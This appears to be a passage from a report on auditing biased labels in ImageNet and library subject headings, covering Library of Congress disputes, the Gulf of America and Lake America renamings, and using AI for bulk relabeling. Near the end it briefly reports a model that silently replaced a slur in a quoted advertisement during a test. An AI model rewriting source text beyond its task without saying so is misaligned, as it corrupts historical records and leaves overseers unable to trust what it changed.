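Some vocabularies are short enough to check in full. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reports a check of every label for people in ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labeled photographs that many developers had used to train image-recognition programs. ImageNet's labels came from WordNet, a database of English words, and 2,832 of them were for kinds of people. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 of these (56%) as offensive or as potentially offensive when misapplied.

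Some of the problem labels in ImageNet were slurs, but others were ordinary words such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist". These were a problem because a program would learn to apply them to strangers based on their looks. A library still needs them as headings for books about orphans and Zen Buddhists. An audit of a word list therefore has to specify what the labels are for, and a library can't simply adopt another field's list of bad words.

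Online workers then rated how easily each of the remaining 1,239 labels called up a mental picture, from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues advised developers to train only on the 158 labels that averaged at least 4.

The European DE-BIAS project looked for disputed terms in the records of museums, archives and libraries. *Don't Erase, Inform!* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's list of 687 terms in five languages, drawn from published sources and from 12 sessions with members of the communities concerned and their allies. Each term comes with an explanation of the problem. About a quarter of the terms are harmless in some contexts, as "race" is in a report on a cycling event, so a language model checks how each record uses them.

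A random selection of records contained too few disputed terms to test the tool, so the team searched 5 million records for terms on the list instead. A group of 145 people, including heritage professionals and members of affected communities, voted on whether the flags were right. The share of correct flags, or precision, was 0.70 with simple word matching and 0.87 with the language model and a filter for proper names. The model made the tool almost 20 times slower. It also performed worse on Dutch, where none of the models tested scored above 0.76.

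The 0.87 is good evidence that the language model helps, but it isn't the share of correct flags a visitor to the website would see, because the team balanced the test so that rare terms counted about as much as common ones and didn't reweight the results to reflect how often each term appears. They also tested only texts in which the tool had found a term, so they couldn't measure recall. When they ran the tool on 7.9 million records from Europeana, a shared website for European collections, it made more than 77,000 annotations, but that count doesn't show how many disputed terms it missed.

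Community members pointed out a more basic limit. Many records leave out the relationships and histories that matter to these communities, and a tool that looks for words can't find what is missing. It can, however, mark terms as disputed, which most collections don't do. *How Contentious Terms About People and Cultures are Used* (2023) examined four large linked datasets and found that most of the disputed English and Dutch terms were still in frequent use and rarely marked as disputed.

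### Who should judge the results

Twelve students in one university department flagged more than half of ImageNet's labels for people. The students were from four countries, but a group of retired catalogers or Buddhists might have flagged different labels.

It helps to ask each group about what it knows. Catalogers can tell whether a heading follows the rules and whether readers will find the book under it. Creators know what they wrote about, and in Bullard's interviews they often objected to headings that were correct but hid the point of the work. The people a book describes are the best judges of what they should be called. A librarian serving a Tribal Nation told Walsh and colleagues that vendors who label books "Indigenous" assume a book about Cherokee experience has something to do with the Mandan people of North Dakota. Readers with opposing political views can spot slant that people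 who share the cataloger's views would miss.

None of these groups should decide every question alone. Creators may want a flattering label, and a heading that both political camps accept may still misdescribe the book.

Many auditors combine the judges' answers into one verdict, which hides how much the judges disagreed. In the DE-BIAS votes, the organizers settled any case in which the two sides were less than two votes apart. This was a practical way to finish the dataset, but it made a flag that divided the voters almost evenly look the same as one they all accepted. In ImageNet, workers broadly agreed about how easy it was to picture a nurse but not about a "waltzer", and a single average can't show that difference.

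*Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (Havens, Terras and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of combining several people's judgments into one dataset. Five people had marked gender bias in 11,888 descriptions from the University of Edinburgh's archives, including omissions, as when a description names Picasso and then mentions only "his mistress". They agreed poorly on omissions and stereotypes, with an average F1 of 0.427. The combined dataset kept almost everything that any of them had marked, although each had marked only about two-thirds of it. The best program trained on this dataset had an F1 of 0.761 against it.

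The coders' score of 0.427 measures their agreement with one another, while the program's 0.761 measures its agreement with their pooled answers, so the gap doesn't show that the program is more reliable. Against the same pool, the coders averaged 0.786, slightly better than the program. Neither score against the pool shows whether a particular description is biased, because the pool treats one person's objection the same as an objection from everyone.

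Havens and colleagues then showed examples to ten archivists, librarians and other heritage staff, who soon found that the coders had repeated the bias they were looking for by marking "surgeon" as an occupation but not "housekeeping". The staff also worried that somebody might delete gendered words. In old records, "Mrs." and a surname may be the only evidence of who a woman was. One participant described how such a record had helped to identify the woman in a painting, whose money had built an art collection. The staff showed little interest in the accuracy scores.

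An auditor can keep the disagreement by storing every answer separately, with the judge's group and reason. Suppose ten people from each of four groups review two headings:

| Objections from | First heading | Second heading |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogers | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Creators | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| People described | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Readers with opposed views | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
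| All judges | 25% | 25% |

A simple measure of the difference is the spread between groups:

spread = highest group's rate − lowest group's rate

The gap between the groups' rejection rates is 10 percentage points for the first heading and 100 for the second. The first heading irritates a few people in every group, and the library can probably leave it alone. The second is rejected by everyone it describes, yet a majority vote would have kept it. The last group's results also need to be split, with a separate row for each political side. Otherwise, a heading that offends only one side will look mildly unpopular with both.

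Even with better records of disagreement, a library must still decide whose objection should win. A member of a Traveler community asked Edinburgh's archive to replace "Highland traveler", now widely considered derogatory, with "Gypsy Roma Traveler". But the person in the records, who had died, had called themselves a "Highland traveler". An auditor could count how many people object to each term and how many records a search for it returns, but those counts wouldn't settle whether to follow the community's wishes or the person's own words. Most of the staff favored keeping both terms, with an explanation, and admitted that the result would be clumsy to read.

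## Changing a heading, and the records and models that use it

Suppose an audit finds that the people a heading describes all object to it. The library can propose a replacement to the Library of Congress, use another term in its own catalog, or do both. The old term will remain in existing records, and in the models trained on them, until someone updates each separately.

### How a proposal reaches the Library of Congress

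Outside libraries have been able to propose headings since about 1993 through SACO, a cooperative program. Bailund and colleagues explain that a cataloger needs a work that calls for the new heading, plus evidence from published or reference sources that people use the term. Reviews, blog posts and social media threads can also count as evidence. The Library puts the proposal on a monthly "tentative list" and takes comments. Its policy division then accepts the heading, sends it back for revision or rejects it, and publishes its reasons for leaving a heading out.

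Part of this procedure resulted from the *Illegal aliens* dispute. *A Path for Moving Forward with Local Changes*, by George, Grant and colleagues, quotes a 2017 direction from Congress that the Library publish its process and consider the wording of current laws among its sources. The Library's instruction to use "neutral (i.e., unbiased) terminology" dates from the same year.

The Library cited that instruction in 2024 when it rejected the heading *White flight*, the usual name for white residents leaving a neighborhood as Black residents move in. The proposal cited a book with the phrase in its title, two encyclopedias and Wikipedia. The Library replied that it had no pattern for headings that combine a migration with its social cause. Catalogers pointed out that the Library already had *Amenity migration*, for people who move somewhere pleasant, but got no answer. A better argument for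 the refusal is that "flight" implies a motive, and some of those residents may have moved for cheaper land or new jobs, though a book making that argument would need the heading too.

The Library rejected *White fragility* in 2020 because it didn't want to start naming feelings or character traits as belonging to one race or ethnic group. Bailund and colleagues counter that it has *Post-apartheid depression*, which covers the feelings of white Afrikaners. The parallel isn't exact, since that heading doesn't name a race. Their March 2026 study mentions no later acceptance of *White fragility*, though it reports later acceptances of other rejected terms, such as *White privilege*, which the Library rejected twice before accepting *White privilege (Social structure)* in 2022. Older accounts of the Library refusing to change *Slaves* are out of date, because the heading became *Enslaved persons*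 in 2023.

The Library sometimes refuses to change a heading because of the work involved. In 2020 it turned down a change from *Juvenile delinquents* to *Juvenile prisoners*, saying it would be "practically impossible to examine the entire file". Many young offenders never go to prison, so someone would have had to check each book to see whether the new heading fit.

Comments can affect the Library's decisions. In late 2024 a proposal to rename *Trans-exclusionary radical feminism* as *Gender-critical feminism*, the name its supporters prefer, drew more than 300 emails demanding rejection. The Library rejected it and cited the emails. Bailund and colleagues welcome the result, but the number of emails mostly reflects which side is better organized, and the other side could be better organized next time.

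### The Gulf of Mexico, Denali and Lake Ontario

On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America and to call Denali Mount McKinley again. The Library of Congress (2025) changed its headings to *America, Gulf of* and *McKinley, Mount (Alaska)* that March and kept the old names as cross-references.

The cataloger Violet Fox (2026), in *Library of Congress*, recounts that the Library announced the 45 proposed revisions on the morning of February 18, with comments due the same day. The usual comment period is three weeks. The Library of Congress (2026) acted even faster after Trump ordered Lake Ontario renamed Lake America on August 27, 2026. It published its list without a comment period, citing a 1947 law on standardizing place names within the government.

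| Change | Started | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| *Illegal aliens* to two headings | Proposal in mid-2014 | November 2021 |
| *Chehalis Indians* to *Sts'ailes Indians* | List for June 2025 | May 2026 |
| Gulf of Mexico and Denali | Announced February 18, 2025 | March 2025 |
| Lake Ontario to Lake America | Scheduled September 3, 2026 | September 11, 2026 |

The comparison is a little unfair. The Library of Congress took almost a year over *Sts'ailes Indians* partly because it had put most outside proposals on hold in 2025 while it moved to a new catalog system. Renaming a lake is also far simpler than splitting *Illegal aliens*. But neither point explains why the Library didn't wait three weeks for comments.

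The grounds were different too. *Name Changes for Gulf of Mexico & Mount Denali* (2025) reproduces the Library's reply to its critics, that it defers to the US Board on Geographic Names, and the objections of the American Library Association's subject committee. The committee argued that "Gulf of America" was less than a month old, so hardly any books used it, and that Alaska Native communities had used "Denali" for centuries. It also argued that the two gulfs weren't the same place, because the president's order renamed only the US continental shelf area, as far as the boundary with Mexico and Cuba. The approved list supports this objection, because it puts *Campeche, Bay of (Mexico)*, which lies off the Mexican coast, under *America, Gulf of*.

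There is a decent case for deferring to the Board, because countries disagree about the names of many seas and islands and a fixed rule keeps catalogers out of those disputes. Abandoning the rule because they disliked one president's choice would also have been political. But the Library also tells catalogers in its manual to consult other standard authorities, and Fox notes that LCSH already departs from the Board by using *Great Britain* instead of *United Kingdom*.

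The rule also relies on the Board to judge the name. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration Actions* (2026) explains that the Board normally weighs local usage and coordinates with Canada on shared features. When a president orders a name, the Board's ordinary policies generally don't apply, and it publishes the name. The Library therefore deferred to a board that had no say in the name. It kept a heading from *White flight*, a term with decades of scholarship behind it, but gave one to a name that had existed for a few weeks.

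Fox calls the haste "anticipatory obedience", meaning obeying before anyone gives an order, but concedes that members of Congress may have quietly asked for the changes.

Canada's national library announced its own heading for Lake Ontario on September 25 and told its staff to stop assigning the American one, according to Librarianship.ca's *Library and Archives Canada adds “Ontario, Lake”* (2026).

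### Replacing a term in one library's records

Libraries that dislike an official heading can use their own term without waiting for a new heading. The Hennepin County Library in Minnesota, where Sanford Berman worked, was using "Undocumented workers" by 1981. In 2019 a working group of the American Library Association asked libraries how they were replacing *Illegal aliens* and got 40 responses. George and colleagues report that some libraries added "Undocumented immigrants" beside the official heading, some replaced the heading in the record, and others changed only what readers saw on screen.

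The last method is the easiest to undo, because the official heading is still in the record and updates normally when the Library changes it. California State University's libraries adopted this method in January 2020. The State University of New York also changed the records themselves that summer, so that its staff wouldn't have to see the old term either. By August its rules had replaced "illegal aliens" with "undocumented immigrants", except in records from a central index that its software supplier controls.

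The old term often came back. Many libraries reported that automatic updates from vendors could overwrite their changes, and new records kept arriving with the official heading. Libraries also chose different replacements. *Alien detention centers* became "Undocumented immigrant centers" in one plan and "Immigrant detention centers" in another, so a reader who moved between catalogs had to guess the new term again. Of 34 libraries that answered a question about reactions, 26 reported only positive ones, but these came mainly from staff and administrators, and the survey doesn't show whether readers found more books.

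After the Library changed its own headings in November 2021, these libraries had to decide whether to adopt *Noncitizens* and *Illegal immigration* or keep maintaining "Undocumented immigrants" themselves.

The University of Denver's work on the heading *Indians of North America* gives a better idea of the labor involved. A university committee had concluded that the school's founder, John Evans, was culpable for the 1864 massacre of Cheyenne and Arapaho people at Sand Creek, and the librarians wanted to stop adding to the harm. They sent a survey to 52 tribal libraries. Most respondents preferred "Indigenous" to "Indians", though one was content with the existing heading. Everyone interviewed afterward said that no single term fits so many peoples and that headings should ideally name the particular nations.

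The librarians replaced "Indians" with "Indigenous peoples" in five broad headings and told catalogers to use even the new headings as little as possible. They made local authority records, with the official headings as cross-references, and had the software link incoming books to the local records so that vendor updates wouldn't restore the old term. The university's law library objected that "Indigenous" has a specific meaning in international law, so its readers still see the official headings.

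The pilot took two years and had changed 660 records when the librarians wrote it up. Most of that time seems to have gone into research and persuasion rather than editing. The software rules also apply to every later record. A second library could copy them fairly quickly, but it would still need to talk to its own readers.

### How long each part of a system keeps the old term

When the official name changes, an AI system that suggests headings can go on using the old one in several places.

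| Where the old name is | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| A program that looks headings up online | Until its next lookup |
| A downloaded copy of the vocabulary | Until the next download |
| Validator rules and prompts | Until somebody edits them |
| Stored embeddings | Until somebody recomputes them |
| The model's training | Until the developer trains a new model, and often longer |

Prompts are easy to change, but an old heading in one is easy to overlook, especially in a sample record that a developer pasted in two years ago. The old heading lasts longest in what a model learned from training. A model trained before September 2026 had no catalog records with *America, Lake* in its training data and may "correct" it to the old heading. A newer model's training data will include the new heading, but probably far less often than "Lake Ontario".

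Even a correct update to a heading can cause a less obvious problem with stored embeddings. Suppose a book on shrimp fishing uses "Gulf of Mexico" throughout. Its description scores 0.91 against *Mexico, Gulf of* but only 0.62 against the new heading, *America, Gulf of*, and 200 other headings score higher. A program that keeps the best 200 candidates would then drop the Gulf heading. The solution is to compute embeddings for the cross-references as well and link them all to the same heading.

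A library could update its whole system as follows:

1. Store a permanent number with each label, not just its wording. The Library of Congress kept the same record number when it renamed the Gulf, so a catalog that uses the number can show the new name without anyone editing a book's record.
2. Save each version of the vocabulary, with dates and the reason for the change.
3. Decide what kind of change it is. For a renaming, the number is enough. If the Library has split or merged headings, someone has to look at the books again.
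4. Update the vocabulary, validator and prompts together, and search the sample records for the old term.
5. Recompute the embeddings for the heading, for longer headings that include it, such as *Oil spills—Mexico, Gulf of*, and for the books that have any of them. Build this as a new index and leave the old one running.
6. Try both indexes on the same set of books, including some that should not get the heading, and switch over only if the new one does at least as well.
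7. On each changed label, record the date, the vocabulary version and the previous heading. Keep the old index until it is clear that nobody needs it.

Saved versions of the authority file are useful even when no headings are renamed. *Invitation to sign two open letters to the Library of Congress*, a June 2026 message to librarians, reports that the Library may delete its authority records for headings with form subdivisions as soon as 2027. A validator that follows the current file would then reject headings that were correct when catalogers assigned them. If it also has a dated copy of the earlier file, it can distinguish those headings from errors.

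To undo a heading change accurately, a library also needs to know which books the change affected. Say a library has 800 books under *Illegal aliens* and 200 that its own catalogers put under "Undocumented immigrants". It replaces the first term with the second, and later has to undo the change. A program that swaps the terms back will put all 1,000 books under *Illegal aliens*, including the 200 that never had that heading. If each label has its previous heading attached, the program can restore the right 800.

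### When governments reverse each other

Federal records used the name "Mount McKinley" for Denali until 2015 and have used it again since 2025. The name could change again, because a bill in Congress would restore "Denali". In 2025 the Senate also passed a spending bill that would have barred the use of its funds to promote any name other than "Denali", but the final law left that out. The House has passed a bill to make "Gulf of America" permanent for federal use.

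A system that applies every change immediately would follow each reversal. Other libraries would update on their own schedules, and models trained in different years would have learned different names, so the records would gradually contain a mixture of names. Lake Ontario is harder because two governments disagree about its name at the same time. If the system always used the latest notice, it would have changed the heading to Lake America on September 11 and back to Lake Ontario two weeks later.

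A dated vocabulary can hold both names if it also records whose they are:

| Authority | Name | From |
|---|---|---|
| Library of Congress | *Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)* | Before 2026 |
| Library of Congress | *America, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)* | September 11, 2026 |
| Library and Archives Canada | *Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)* | September 25, 2026 |

Each library can then choose an authority. Similarly, Google Maps shows "Lake America" to users in the United States and "Lake Ontario" to users in Canada, according to the Congressional Research Service.

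Libraries also have little reason to hurry. If a library adds the new name as a cross-reference on the first day, people can search by that name right away, so the library can take a year to decide which name to display. This doesn't apply to slurs, because displaying them causes the harm.

### Who should decide

The main reasons to leave names to the Library of Congress are cost and consistency. Its claim to legitimacy is weaker. Libraries in Canada and elsewhere use LCSH without any vote on it, and the lake shows how directly US politics can affect their catalogs. Bailund and colleagues want an outside advisory group with real power over headings, including members of the communities described. They would exclude organizations that claim to speak for a marginalized community while leaving out some of its members. That is sensible, but someone would have to decide which organizations to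 exclude, and the dispute over that could be as bitter as one over a heading.

A local library can ask the people it serves which headings to use, as Denver did. This takes staff time, and the resulting headings may not match any other catalog. Preferences differed even within one university, where the law library wanted the official terms.

Vocabularies run by the communities they describe, or by specialists in a subject, are more likely to use the right words. The Library of Congress sometimes relies on them. When it rejected *Sexual minority high school students*, it suggested catalogers use the Homosaurus for that topic. But each of these vocabularies covers only part of a general library's collection, and matching its terms to LCSH can add misleading labels, as Emory University found.

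Libraries could get much of the benefit of all three by sharing the numbers and choosing the names themselves. The National Library of Israel's *Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)* record has a Hebrew name, the old English heading and the Library of Congress number that now belongs to *America, Lake*. A program can use that number to match books in the two catalogs, whatever name each uses for the lake. This works for disputes over wording, but not for *White flight*, which has no number because the Library of Congress never accepted it. Libraries would still need another vocabulary for refused concepts.

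### Relabeling a whole catalog with AI

The Library's reason for keeping *Juvenile delinquents*, that nobody could examine the whole file, is much weaker now. Suppose 9,000 records need a decision. At ten minutes each, one cataloger would take 1,500 hours, or about ten months. A language model could read all the descriptions in about a day. If it decides 8,000 and refers the 1,000 unclear ones to the cataloger, those will take about five weeks. If 3% of the model's decisions are wrong, 240 records will be mislabeled. A random check of 400 of its decisions should find about a dozen of these errors, enough to estimate the error rate before any changes go live.

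A model can also avoid mistakes that a simple replacement rule would make. While cleaning up their records, some of the libraries in George and colleagues' survey found that catalogers had assigned *Aliens* to books about extraterrestrials. Replacing every *Aliens* with *Noncitizens* would have grouped those books with works on immigration. A model that processes the books' summaries should be able to distinguish the two subjects.

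A model given a broad instruction, such as to remove outdated language, may rewrite a title or a quotation, much as one model in the University of Texas test silently replaced a slur in an old advertisement. The program should therefore be able to edit only the subject fields.

Even a correct relabeling can make the past harder to see. In 2025 the Library of Congress renamed its heading for Second World War campaigns in the Gulf of Mexico and added "Gulf of America Oil Spill, 2010" as a cross-reference for the BP disaster, a name nobody used in 2010. The cross-reference is harmless because it only helps people search. Overwriting a heading does more damage because it removes evidence of how a library classified its books. A historian may want to know how long a library filed gay novels under abnormal psychology, or when it stopped using *Cripples*. Keeping each former heading in a dated field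 that readers don't normally see would preserve that evidence without displaying insulting terms.

The labor of changing thousands of records has delayed many good reforms, but it has also protected catalogs by making it hard for any official to rename things throughout them on a whim. With a model, a library could carry out such an order in an afternoon. It could restore some of the delay by having a named person approve each bulk change and by publishing a sample of the new labels for comment before they replace the old ones.
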